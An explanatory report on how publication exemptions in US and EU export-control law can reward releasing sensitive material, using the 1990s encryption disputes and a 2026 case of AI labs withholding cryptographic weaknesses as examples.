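# How publication exemptions in control law can reward releasing dangerous artifacts

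## How control laws exempt published material

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission to transfer certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or foreign people. Many of the items they cover are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Examples include a precision machine tool, a culture of a dangerous virus, and a program that breaks into other people's computers. Most of these laws also contain a publication exemption, which exempts software or information that is available to the public.

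There are good reasons for such exemptions, but they can make publishing a way to avoid regulation. Someone who holds a sensitive program or design may need a license to send it to two trusted colleagues abroad, but not to post it on a website where anyone can download it. The strength of this incentive depends on the wording of the exemption and on what the holder stood to gain from sharing the material more narrowly.

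### Licenses, and exports that cross no border

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use exports. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. In the European Union, a single dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, binds every member state, and national authorities handle license applications.

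An export license is permission that an exporter must obtain before exporting. Under the ITAR, as the State Department set them out in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, exporters need this approval to send a defense article abroad unless an exemption applies. Applicants must first register with the department, which can refuse an application if it thinks national security or foreign policy calls for that. On the same grounds, it can later suspend or revoke a license without notice. It can also monitor what recipients do with the exports. Applying therefore involves a wait and the risk of refusal as well as paperwork.

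Licenses can also be narrow. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guide for research organizations, describes an individual authorization as covering one exporter and one end-user. Broader authorizations exist, but a laboratory sharing a controlled design with a dozen foreign partners may face much more work than one sharing it with a single partner.

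The US dual-use rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover only commodities, software and technology that are "subject to the EAR." The Bureau of Industry and Security kept this limit in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). An item subject to the EAR may or may not need a license, depending on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used. An item outside the EAR needs no EAR license wherever it goes. The publication exemption removes an item from the regulations altogether, rather than granting it a license in advance or applying a lighter requirement.

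"Technology" in these laws means information. The EU definition covers the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use listed goods, and the Commission gives the example of maraging steel, a very strong alloy on the control list. A paper that describes the steel without explaining how to make it contains no controlled technology, but one that sets out a new production process reaching the listed performance does, unless the process is already public or the work counts as basic scientific research.

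Information of this kind can be exported without a physical shipment. The EU definition of export covers sending software or technology by e-mail, fax or telephone, including describing the technology in a voice call. It also covers making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. American law also treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. An engineer in Texas can therefore export controlled technology by describing it to a colleague in the same office who is on a temporary work visa.

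### The general test in the EAR

The general American test is in section 734.7(a) of the EAR. The text in force in August 2026, which appears in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's running online edition of its regulations, treats unclassified technology or software as "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Published material is not subject to the EAR. The section gives five examples of how material can qualify:

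- subscriptions open to any individual who wants to buy them;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including a post on a website open to the public;
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or the like, with the intention that it will become public if accepted.

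The exemption covers only material released without "restrictions". Charging a price is not a restriction, as the subscription example shows, and the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that copyright is not one either. A confidentiality agreement would be a restriction, as would a rule that recipients may not pass the file on. People ordinarily use such measures to share sensitive material carefully, but each of them keeps the material subject to the EAR.

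The general test does not depend on how dangerous the material is. A controlled process for making missile parts qualifies in the same way as a soap recipe, provided that neither is classified. The section makes only two exceptions by subject, for some encryption software and for files that a machine can turn directly into a gun. Physical objects never qualify. The University of Pittsburgh advises its staff in *Education and Research* that there is no such thing as public-domain hardware.

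The manuscript example is the one place where the test protects sharing with a few chosen people. An author may send a draft to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organizers of an open conference, but only if the author plans to make the work public. Suppose a chemist e-mails a controlled dataset to a colleague in Delhi. The e-mail is exempt if the colleague is reviewing the dataset for a journal, but it may need a license if the two have agreed to keep the data between themselves because it is hazardous.

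The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received complaints about the definition of "published" when it revised the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). One commenter said the wording seemed to let a person take controlled technology out of the EAR simply by releasing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for the post to stay up. A third warned of "the risk of intentional abuse". BIS disputed none of this. It confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR and left the test unchanged.

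Some doubt remains about sanctions, which are a separate body of law. Pittsburgh tells its researchers that no restrictions apply to public material, and that people from embargoed countries may download it from the university's website. But Stony Brook University, in *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, warns that sending even public information to an embargoed country can require a license. Both can be right if posting material for anyone to download differs from sending it to a particular sanctioned recipient, but a holder who reads only Pittsburgh's advice might not realize that sending it can require a license.

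### The EU and ITAR versions

The EU exemption uses almost the same words as the American one. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines technology or software as "in the public domain" if it has been "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and adds that copyright restrictions do not change this status. General notes at the front of the control list exempt technology and software that meet the definition, though the note for nuclear software has no such clause. The EU and American texts are similar because the EU takes its list from international arrangements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods, and BIS describes its own definition as substantially the same as the wording of those arrangements.

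The Commission's research guide explains what "restrictions" means. Charging a fee or requiring registration does not take material out of the public domain, as long as everybody is allowed to pay or register. Material is not in the public domain if the owner decides person by person who gets access. A new version of the EU list took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), a summary of the changes by the trade-software company AEB, lists none to this exemption. The whole regulation is under review, and MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported a public consultation, due to close in October, on whether it remains fit for purpose.

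The ITAR, which control military information, also have a "public domain" exclusion. *Publicly available, public domain, and open source*, from the University of Nevada, Reno, explains that the two American regimes share the idea but differ over how information can become public. The ITAR definition, reproduced in its current form in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, covers information that is published and generally accessible through a closed list of channels: newsstands and bookstores, open subscriptions, second-class mail, libraries, patents, and open conferences in the United States. Posting on the internet is not listed separately, and public release in any form not on the list counts only after the responsible US agency has approved it. The Department of State proposed revising the definition in *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), but the list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.11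 Public domain* (2016) remains today, renumbered as § 120.34.

### Why the exemptions exist

Free speech is the reason for exempting published material that has the most legal force, at least in the United States. The First Amendment protects publication, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make a speaker get permission before speaking. Requiring a license to publish a scientific paper looks very much like a prior restraint. How far the same protection extends to software is a harder question, which came before the courts in the 1990s in lawsuits over encryption code.

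Another reason for the exemptions is that researchers check and build on one another's work, and requiring a license for every paper in a listed field would slow that down. According to Pittsburgh, the two US agencies adopted the exclusions on grounds of "public interest, research and innovations". In Europe, recital 13 of the dual-use regulation, in the copy that Lexaris hosts, acknowledges universities' commitment to the free exchange of ideas, but it does so while listing their difficulties with export control. The remedy it offers is awareness-raising.

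Another rationale for the exemption is that controlling published material is futile. Once a file is public, requiring a license to send it abroad burdens only the people who comply and doesn't keep the file from anyone who wants it. The Commission's guide comes close to this rationale when it describes the exemption as covering what "anyone can obtain".

These reasons do not all support the same exemption. Futility justifies exempting material that is already public, but not its first release, when control could still have made a difference. It is also a weaker reason for exempting a file that was on an obscure website for only an afternoon, though the EAR test may still treat that file as published. Free speech and open science do support exempting the first release. But none of the three reasons justifies treating a careful disclosure to two people more strictly than a disclosure to the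 whole world. If anything, free speech should protect a private letter as well as a book. The stricter treatment of private sharing is better understood as a result of how the rules were drafted, since the drafters began with a rule covering all transfers abroad and then exempted the public ones.

### Three effects on people who hold sensitive material

The reward for publishing an artifact (any program, design, dataset or document that someone could release) is relief from the legal burden of holding it unpublished. Even a holder that doesn't distribute the artifact can face this burden. For example, a company whose foreign engineers work on controlled source code in California may need deemed-export licenses for those engineers, but it no longer needs the licenses once it posts the code online. A holder with no foreign staff, customers or partners may get no reward.

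Limited sharing means giving an artifact to chosen recipients instead of to everyone. The penalty on limited sharing is the burden that falls on this cautious course but not on full publication. The same clause of a regulation often creates both this penalty and the reward for publishing. The reward is the difference between a holder's legal position before and after publication, while the penalty is the difference between sharing the artifact with a few people and publishing it. Under export law, the penalty attaches to sharing with foreign recipients. An American company can usually give a dual-use file to other Americans at home without a license, so the burden falls on international collaborations.

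Decontrol by another's publication occurs when one party's release frees other parties' comparable artifacts from control. If a rule exempts only published information, the release helps anyone who holds the same information. A broader rule could exempt anything no more capable than what is already public, and one release would then free rival products even if they share no code with it.

A release can exempt material from control even if it was not legitimate. A commenter on the definition that BIS proposed in 2015 noted that it did not seem to address information posted by someone other than the rightful owner. BIS agreed, and said in the 2016 final rule that other laws and regulations cover such cases. The European Commission takes a similar position on controlled material that reached the public without a license. It treats the original release as a violation, but it does not blame a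 researcher who later uses the material, and including the material does not make the new work a controlled item. Both positions are fair to innocent users, but they also mean that the least careful holder of a piece of knowledge, or a thief, can determine its legal status for everyone else.

### Whether publishing itself needs permission

A publication exemption can depend only on whether the material is already public. The law can also require approval before publication. Without that requirement, a holder can free the material from the controls by publishing it.

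The general EAR test does not require approval. BIS used to print official questions and answers with the regulations, and Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* reproduces them. One concerns a scientist who wants to publish abroad in a field where exports to every country except Canada need a license. The scientist needs no license to send the paper to a foreign publisher, because the EAR do not cover technology that is already public or technology "made public by the transaction in question". The transfer that would otherwise have been an illegal export therefore exempts the paper from the rules. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) adds that the answer would change if an employer or sponsor had restricted publication.

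The Commission reads the nearly identical European words the other way. Under its guide, the exemption does not cover material that is not yet public, even if the author intends to release it, and releasing it without authorization "could be a violation of export controls". This reading is possible because the definition of export includes making a file available electronically to people outside the EU, as posting it on an open website does. The Commission expects the burden to be small, because few papers consist entirely of controlled technology and only the controlled passages would need a license before the author sends or publishes them. However, the guide is not binding, and it says only that release "could" be a violation. The regulation itself refers only to material that "has been made available", and a national authority might be less strict.

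The ITAR explicitly require approval for public release in general, but they don't state that requirement for the bookstores, libraries and patents listed earlier. It is therefore debatable whether an author can put unapproved technical data into the public domain by printing a book.

Where advance approval applies and people obey it, a holder can no longer escape the regime by publishing. The only remaining reward for publishing is any advantage in seeking permission to publish rather than permission to share privately. Material can still be decontrolled when someone else publishes it, because an approval rule can punish a person who ignores it but cannot make a public file secret again. Advance approval also faces a free-speech objection, since it requires permission before speech, the kind of rule that American courts like least.

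### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has built powerful software and can profit from it in three ways. It can run a hosted service, which customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. It can give copies to a few foreign partners. Or it can publish the software for everyone, gaining reputation, free improvements from outsiders and some consulting work. The law requires a license costing 25 for the first two options but exempts publication. All figures here are invented, and the harm is an expected value, so it already accounts for the likelihood of misuse.

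| | Hosted service | Limited sharing | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain before legal costs | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| Cost of license | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Developer's net gain | 75 | 85 | 90 |
| Expected harm to others | 5 | 10 | 60 |

With no law, the developer would choose limited sharing, gain 110 and impose an expected harm of 10. With the license requirement and the exemption, limited sharing brings in only 85, so the developer publishes and gets 90. Publishing gains the developer 5 more than licensed sharing would, but adds 50 to the expected harm to everyone else. Even a license that removed all risk from limited sharing would have reduced expected harm by only 10.

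The break-even license cost is 20, the gap between 110 and 90. The developer prefers limited sharing below that cost and publishing above it. The hosted service, the safest of the three options, falls behind publishing once the license costs more than 10. It is never the best choice in this example, because the license costs the same under limited sharing, which stays 10 ahead.

The developer's choice depends more on the unequal treatment than on the size of the burden. If publishing also needed a license costing 25, it would bring in 65, and the original order would return, with limited sharing at 85, the hosted service at 75, and publishing last. The exemption also means that denying a license can increase harm. If an agency denies the license for both controlled options to prevent a harm of 5 or 10, the developer's only remaining option is to publish, which causes a harm of 60 to everyone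 else.

The exemption changes the developer's choice only if publishing is already nearly as attractive as the alternatives. If publishing were worth 60 instead of 90 and everything else stayed the same, the developer would compare 75, 85 and 60 and stay with limited sharing. The license would still reduce the value of limited sharing by 25, but the exemption would not affect what the developer releases unless that reduction exceeded 50. A company that makes its money by selling access to its software, and would lose most of that income by giving the software away, is probably closer to this case than to the one where publishing is worth 90.

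## Encryption source code and the printed books of the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the United States regulated encryption software as a weapon. The ITAR's list of military items included software that could keep information confidential, alongside tanks and body armor, and exporting it required a license from the State Department. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government was concerned about intelligence gathering, because the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and cannot read encrypted ones unless it can break the encryption.

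Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C that people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, which a computer can run. Because source code is text, a publisher can print it in a book. Much of the legal fight over encryption in the 1990s was about whether the law could restrict code on a disk but not the same code in print.

### PGP and the criminal investigation

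In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting e-mail. The Senate was then considering a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read encrypted messages. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for another programmer's lawsuit, Zimmermann explained that he wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal to use. He gave the program away so that it would spread widely.

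PGP appeared on the internet in June 1991 and soon spread abroad. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of violating the ITAR, and in November 1994 its officers questioned him at an airport without his lawyer. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. They declined to explain why and warned against interpreting the decision as a change of policy, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*. As a result, no court decided whether posting encryption software online inside the United States counted as exporting it.

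During the investigation, Zimmermann maintained that he had not put the program on the internet himself. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had sent it to a couple of friends to distribute and had wanted it to spread all over the world. He could not admit this at the time because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. For encryption, electronic publication was therefore not a reliable way to avoid the rules, and it put Zimmermann at risk of prison.

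### Karn's book and Karn's diskette

The State Department treated printed code differently. In February 1994 another engineer, Philip Karn, asked the department whether he needed a license to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code for several encryption methods. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department told him it was a "defense article" and needed a license.

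The difference arose because the ITAR excluded public-domain material from control only if it was "technical data," meaning information about military items. The ITAR treated cryptographic software as a military item itself, so it could not qualify however many people already had it. The U.S. Department of State (1994) gave Karn this explanation when it rejected his first appeal, and added that the code was strategic enough to justify continued licensing.

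Karn sued and lost in the trial court. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) first held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belong on the munitions list. He then assumed that the First Amendment protected the code, but found that the government was controlling it for what it could do on a computer, not for the ideas it expressed. He therefore applied a more lenient test, which required the government to have an important interest and to restrict no more than that interest required. Karn objected that anyone abroad could already get the same code from the book or the internet. Richey answered that whether further exports would harm the country was a foreign-policy judgment for the president.

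The strongest evidence for treating paper and disk differently came from Karn himself. To show how easily a reader could convert the book into software, he had scanned part of it. The scanner confused the digit 0 with the letter O, the compiler found errors he had missed, and the printed code also contained mistakes. After he corrected these, the program still gave wrong results, and he needed another hour to find the last error. In the government's filing on appeal, *Brief for the Appellees*, Hunger, Holder and colleagues pointed out that Karn was an expert who had contributed code to the book. They argued that few foreign readers could do as well, so a diskette would spread strong encryption further than a book would.

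This argument depended on scanning being difficult. The government's lawyers acknowledged that better scanners might lead it to reconsider the status of printed code. The appeals court never ruled on the argument, because President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules at the end of 1996, and the court sent the case back to be reconsidered under those rules.

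The move did not help Karn. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette* (1997), an official told Karn's lawyers that the EAR covered electronic encryption code but not printed encryption code. Unlike other software, encryption software stayed under the EAR even after it was public, whether or not it was available abroad. The new rules had thus made explicit a distinction that the State Department drew case by case. The Commerce Department reserved the option to control printed code that a scanner could read, but it never did so.

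### The PGP books

Zimmermann had already used the exemption for books. In 1995 the MIT Press published *PGP: Source Code and Internals*, which contained the whole program. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) wrote that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. He also pointed out that readers could scan the pages.

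Robert Prior, the book's editor, says in *Declaration of Robert V. Prior* that the press sent page proofs to the State Department in January 1995, seeking official confirmation, and telephoned every week or two for an answer. By June it still had none, so it shipped the book to customers and bookstores in Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. The same day, a State Department official told Prior informally that the NSA wanted the book controlled, but would not put this in writing. The government never tried to stop the sales. By September, Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen, had described in a message, *new source of PGP sourcecode*, how to reconstruct the program by scanning the book.

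Zimmermann's company, PGP, Inc., did this again in 1997 on a much larger scale, printing the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages. In the memoir *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Hoffman (2020), one of the company's managers, recalls that its lawyers helped devise the plan and that the company chose a typeface designed for scanners. Special marks made tabs and spaces visible on the page, and a companion program helped correct scanning errors. Hoffman packed a set of the books into a FedEx box and gave it to an acquaintance, who sent it abroad.

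Volunteers in Europe then turned the books back into software. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work, according to the project's own account, quoted in the blog post *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). They finished the last damaged pages at an outdoor hacker festival in the Netherlands. Hoffman recalls that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry and, about two weeks after meeting the company's lawyer, told the company that selling a book was not illegal. Encryption had moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department months before the books came out, although Hoffman credits the episode with causing that move.

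The scanning project gave foreigners very little they could not already get. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported at the time that an illegally exported copy of the new version was on a Dutch server before the volunteers had finished. The volunteers produced a copy that people outside the United States could use without worrying about how it had left the country. The license in PGP, Inc.'s *PGP International Freeware, Version 5.0 (Source Code Version)* (1997) protected that assurance by covering only code taken directly from the printed books.

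The same license illustrates the penalty on limited sharing. Foreign programmers who sent improvements back to the company had to confirm that no PGP employee had given them technical help, because export rules at the time restricted Americans from helping foreigners develop encryption. The company could publish its entire program worldwide on paper, but an engineer who privately helped one Norwegian volunteer fix a bug might have broken the law.

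Companies also responded to the controls in ways other than printing. A rival company, C2Net, had its encryption software written outside the United States. According to the same 2008 blog post, most companies sold foreign customers weaker products.

### Bernstein, Junger and whether code is speech

Two other lawsuits challenged the controls directly. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether export controls covered its source code and a paper describing it, and the department classified the program as a defense article. Bernstein sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in his favor, first against the ITAR and then against the Commerce Department's version of the controls.

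In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to communicate ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that the rules were a prior restraint and lacked the safeguards the Constitution requires. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, faced no firm deadline and were largely free from court review. The majority confined its ruling to source code and did not decide whether object code is also speech.

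This opinion has no authority as precedent, though writers on technology law still cite it as the case that established that code is speech. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit decided to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement. Her earlier rulings may persuade other judges but do not bind them.

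Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. At the time, the rules required a license to export such code to almost every country (Fromer, 2001, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*). The Commerce Department told Junger that four of his programs needed licenses. It also said that he could export a chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a license to export an electronic copy if the text contained controlled code (*Junger v. Daley*, Sixth Circuit, 2000).

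The trial court ruled that source code is not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. But it did not decide whether the license requirement was constitutional. The rules had changed by then, so it told the trial court to consider whether Junger could challenge the new ones.

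*Junger* is therefore the safer case to cite for the claim that source code is protected speech. Neither *Junger* nor *Bernstein* produced a lasting appellate ruling that the government may not require a license to publish source code, and the court in *Karn* had upheld the controls even while assuming that the code was speech. The government relaxed its rules before a higher court could settle the question.

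### The change of 2000 and the present rule

On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department began allowing the export of publicly available encryption source code without a license or prior review. The exporter had to notify the government by the time of export, by sending either the code's web address or a copy. A rule printed in the Federal Register (2000) made further changes to the treatment of source code that October. A later rule, *Export administration regulations*, confirmed that this notice released both the source code and the matching object code from the special encryption controls.

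At that stage public encryption code no longer needed a license but was still subject to the EAR. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, removed public encryption source code from the EAR once the holder had notified BIS and the NSA, according to the trade lawyer George Thompson. In 2021 BIS dropped the notice requirement for code that uses only standard cryptography.

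The current test has four steps:

1. Does the program fall under 5D002, the control-list entry for encryption software? This entry covers most software that uses strong encryption to keep data confidential. Programs outside it follow the general test for published material.
2. Has the holder made the source code available to the public without restrictions on passing it on? The code still qualifies if companies must pay a royalty to sell products based on it.
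3. Does the code use "non-standard cryptography," meaning secret or proprietary methods that no recognized standards body has adopted and no one has otherwise published? If so, section 742.15(b) requires the holder to e-mail the code's web address or a copy to BIS and the NSA. The holder must write again if the address changes, and must send a new copy of code supplied that way whenever its cryptographic functions change. Code that uses only standard methods needs no notice.
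4. Is the holder also distributing object code? Under section 734.7(b), in the eCFR, object code leaves the EAR only if it is publicly available too and its source code meets the conditions of section 742.15(b).

After giving notice, the holder doesn't have to wait for an answer, and this provision gives the agencies no power to refuse.

Encryption software that fails the test remains subject to the EAR, even if a company offers it as a free download while keeping the source code secret. Other provisions may let the company export such a program without a license, particularly if it is a mass-market product. The law thus rewards the release that discloses the most, since outsiders can study and modify source code far more easily than object code. Section 734.7(b) applies only to software, so papers that explain encryption methods fall under the more generous general test.

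### Published code and identical private code

Two American companies might have identical file-encryption programs that use standard methods, but one posts its source code on a public website and the other keeps it confidential. The company that posts its code has nothing to file, and a customer, contractor or government in another country can download the code.

The second company still has obligations, though far lighter ones than PGP, Inc. faced. License Exception ENC, a standing permission for encryption products, lets it share the code with its foreign employees, contractors and interns for internal work without prior review, according to BIS. Any product they develop remains subject to the EAR and may need official classification before the company can sell it. The company must normally submit a classification request and wait 30 days before giving its source code to a software firm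 in Brazil, and it would need a license to give the code to a Brazilian government agency.

A company that publishes its source code does not have to file a classification request. This reward is probably too small to persuade a company to give up a valuable trade secret, because the request costs little compared with the sales that secrecy may protect. It could matter more to a university group or a small nonprofit, which may have no export lawyer and no revenue from the code, though such groups often publish anyway so that others can check their work.

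### Harm and benefit

The government feared that strong encryption would help foreign governments, criminals and terrorists keep their communications secret. An NSA official told the court in Karn's case that its spread would deny the United States information vital to national security. Zimmermann recalls that Robert Morris, a retired NSA scientist, told him in 2004 that the agency had been particularly worried about PGP's source code because many people would learn from it how to write such software themselves. BIS still gave similar reasons for its remaining controls a decade after the rules changed, warning that people abroad could use encryption to conceal hostile or criminal activities (Federal Register, 2010).

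These fears were reasonable, and the agency surely lost access to some messages. But the public record does not show how many messages it lost or how much they mattered. When President Clinton transferred control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, he declared that courts could not examine the availability of encryption abroad without exposing classified information. Outsiders therefore could not test one of the government's main premises.

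The evidence of benefits is easier to find, though much of it comes from Zimmermann. He reports that human rights groups used PGP to protect witnesses in Guatemala and the Balkans, and that it helped 8,000 civilians escape danger in Kosovo. Those stories are hard to verify. The broader benefit is clear, since browsers, banks and messaging services now rely on strong encryption, and experts find mistakes in it by reading published code. The controls also did damage. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using weak "export-grade" encryption left over from the 1990s.

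Publishing encryption code probably did more good than harm. The printed books can have done very little harm, since copies of PGP were already circulating abroad. Publishing other kinds of sensitive software does not always do more good than harm. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and the government worried that it would also protect the wrong people. Publishing a method for breaking encryption that is already in use exposes everyone who has not yet changed systems.

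### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced findings of that second kind on December 5. They said their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say these flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

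The companies had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and said they were not publishing their methods or the exact timeline of the discoveries. They also did not name any affected algorithm, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out. The public therefore knows that some widely used encryption is flawed and what to replace it with, but not which systems are affected or how an attack would work. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

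News reports disagree about the government's role. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarized a New York Times story that said the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, and wrote that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. VandeHei added that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

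Export law would probably not have stopped the companies from publishing. The control list covers products that defeat encryption as well as products that provide it, so a sufficiently specific unpublished method could count as controlled technology. But under the general test, a paper explaining the method would not be controlled once the companies posted it, and they would not have to submit the encryption notice, which applies only to software. The answer would change if the information were classified, but agencies can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It could also change if the State Department treated the method as military technical data, since the ITAR are stricter about public release.

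It is unclear whether the special rule for "encryption software" in section 734.7(b) covers a working attack program that only breaks encryption. If it does not, publishing the program would remove it from export control under the general test. Even if it does, publishing the full source code would have the same effect, with at most an e-mail to BIS and the NSA.

Sharing the findings privately could be harder. If the companies wanted a cryptographer in Paris to check the mathematics in confidence, they might need a license or have to show that an exception applied. The exemption for draft manuscripts would not help unless they planned to publish.

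The companies nevertheless chose to withhold the method. Anthropic had published other attacks earlier in the year, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, but those did not affect any system in use. This suggests that the danger to existing systems mattered more to Anthropic's decision than the export rules did. The companies' choice does not bind anyone else. The joint statement warned that "American labs are not the only research labs," and a researcher elsewhere who found the same weaknesses could publish them, which would lift the EAR's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI too.

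## University research that is exempt only while it stays open

Researchers usually share their results long before they publish them. If a doctoral student is a foreign citizen and her unpublished data are on a control list, each discussion of the data with her supervisor could be a deemed export. American universities avoid needing licenses for these conversations by relying on the fundamental research exclusion, which frees results from control before publication as long as the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions on doing so. A laboratory that promises to withhold a dangerous result can therefore lose an exemption it already has.

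### The directive of 1985

The exclusion goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985, when the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use. Washington had been debating restraints on scientific communication since a 1976 Defense Science Board report, according to Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), cites a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study led by former Cornell president Dale Corson. The panel concluded that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come from universities and open science.

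Under Reagan's policy, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security required control of federally funded research, the funding agency was to classify it, and to consider doing so before awarding the money. The policy has no category between secret and open for unclassified work that the researchers or their sponsor think too dangerous to publish.

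The directive did not exempt anyone from export control, because it allowed restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes," which include export-control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole for control. Researchers still needed an exemption in the export regulations.

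### The conditions in section 734.8

For dual-use research, that exemption is now section 734.8 of the EAR. The current wording, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, dates from 2016. It sets three conditions:

1. The work is research in science, engineering or mathematics of a kind whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly.
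2. The researchers intend to publish the technology or software in question, which means that they are free to publish it without restriction.
3. They have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that the exclusion does not depend on whether a journal accepts the paper. The exclusion covers only what comes out of the research, so if a sponsor gives the laboratory a controlled design to work from, the design stays controlled.

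Research can undergo some kinds of review before publication without losing the exclusion. A sponsor may check a draft for patentable inventions, if this causes only a temporary delay, and may check that the researchers have not inadvertently revealed proprietary information it gave them. Federal agencies and federally funded research centers may review their own scientists' work. Researchers who voluntarily submit a paper for US government review still count as intending to publish if they release it in line with the outcome.

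No similar provision covers a private sponsor, a university committee or a journal that wants to block a paper because it is dangerous. The third condition mentions only proprietary and national security reasons, but the second requires freedom to publish "without restriction," which also rules out a promise to withhold work on public-health grounds. Researchers can ask colleagues whether a result is too dangerous to print, but they would probably lose the exclusion if they made a binding promise to follow the advice. The exclusion applies again once the restriction expires or the other party lifts it.

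Company laboratories can qualify for the EAR exclusion because section 734.8 does not limit it to universities. One of the section's notes mentions companies among those that may decide to restrict their results. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, that result becomes subject to the EAR. Most commercial product development does not qualify because companies don't ordinarily publish it. The ITAR exclusion covers only research at accredited American institutions of higher learning.

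### A contract with and without a veto

In *Foreign Bribery and Illegal Exports*, a guide for scientists, the lawyers Brzezinski and Brackett (2011) note that most technology under the EAR can go to most countries without a license. Losing the exclusion therefore mainly burdens laboratories that work in tightly controlled fields and have members from countries such as China or Iran. These laboratories are also among the most likely to produce something worth withholding, because the control list is meant to cover sensitive technology.

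Suppose a materials company offers a university laboratory $500,000 to study a new way of making heat-resistant coatings. If the EAR applied, sending the process to China would require a license. The laboratory has four American members and a doctoral student from Shanghai.

In the first version of the contract, the company may read each draft for 60 days before the laboratory submits it. It can point out inventions worth patenting and ask the authors to remove confidential information it supplied, but it cannot block publication. The results are outside the EAR from the first day. The student can work on every part of the project, and the laboratory can e-mail its data to a co-author in China.

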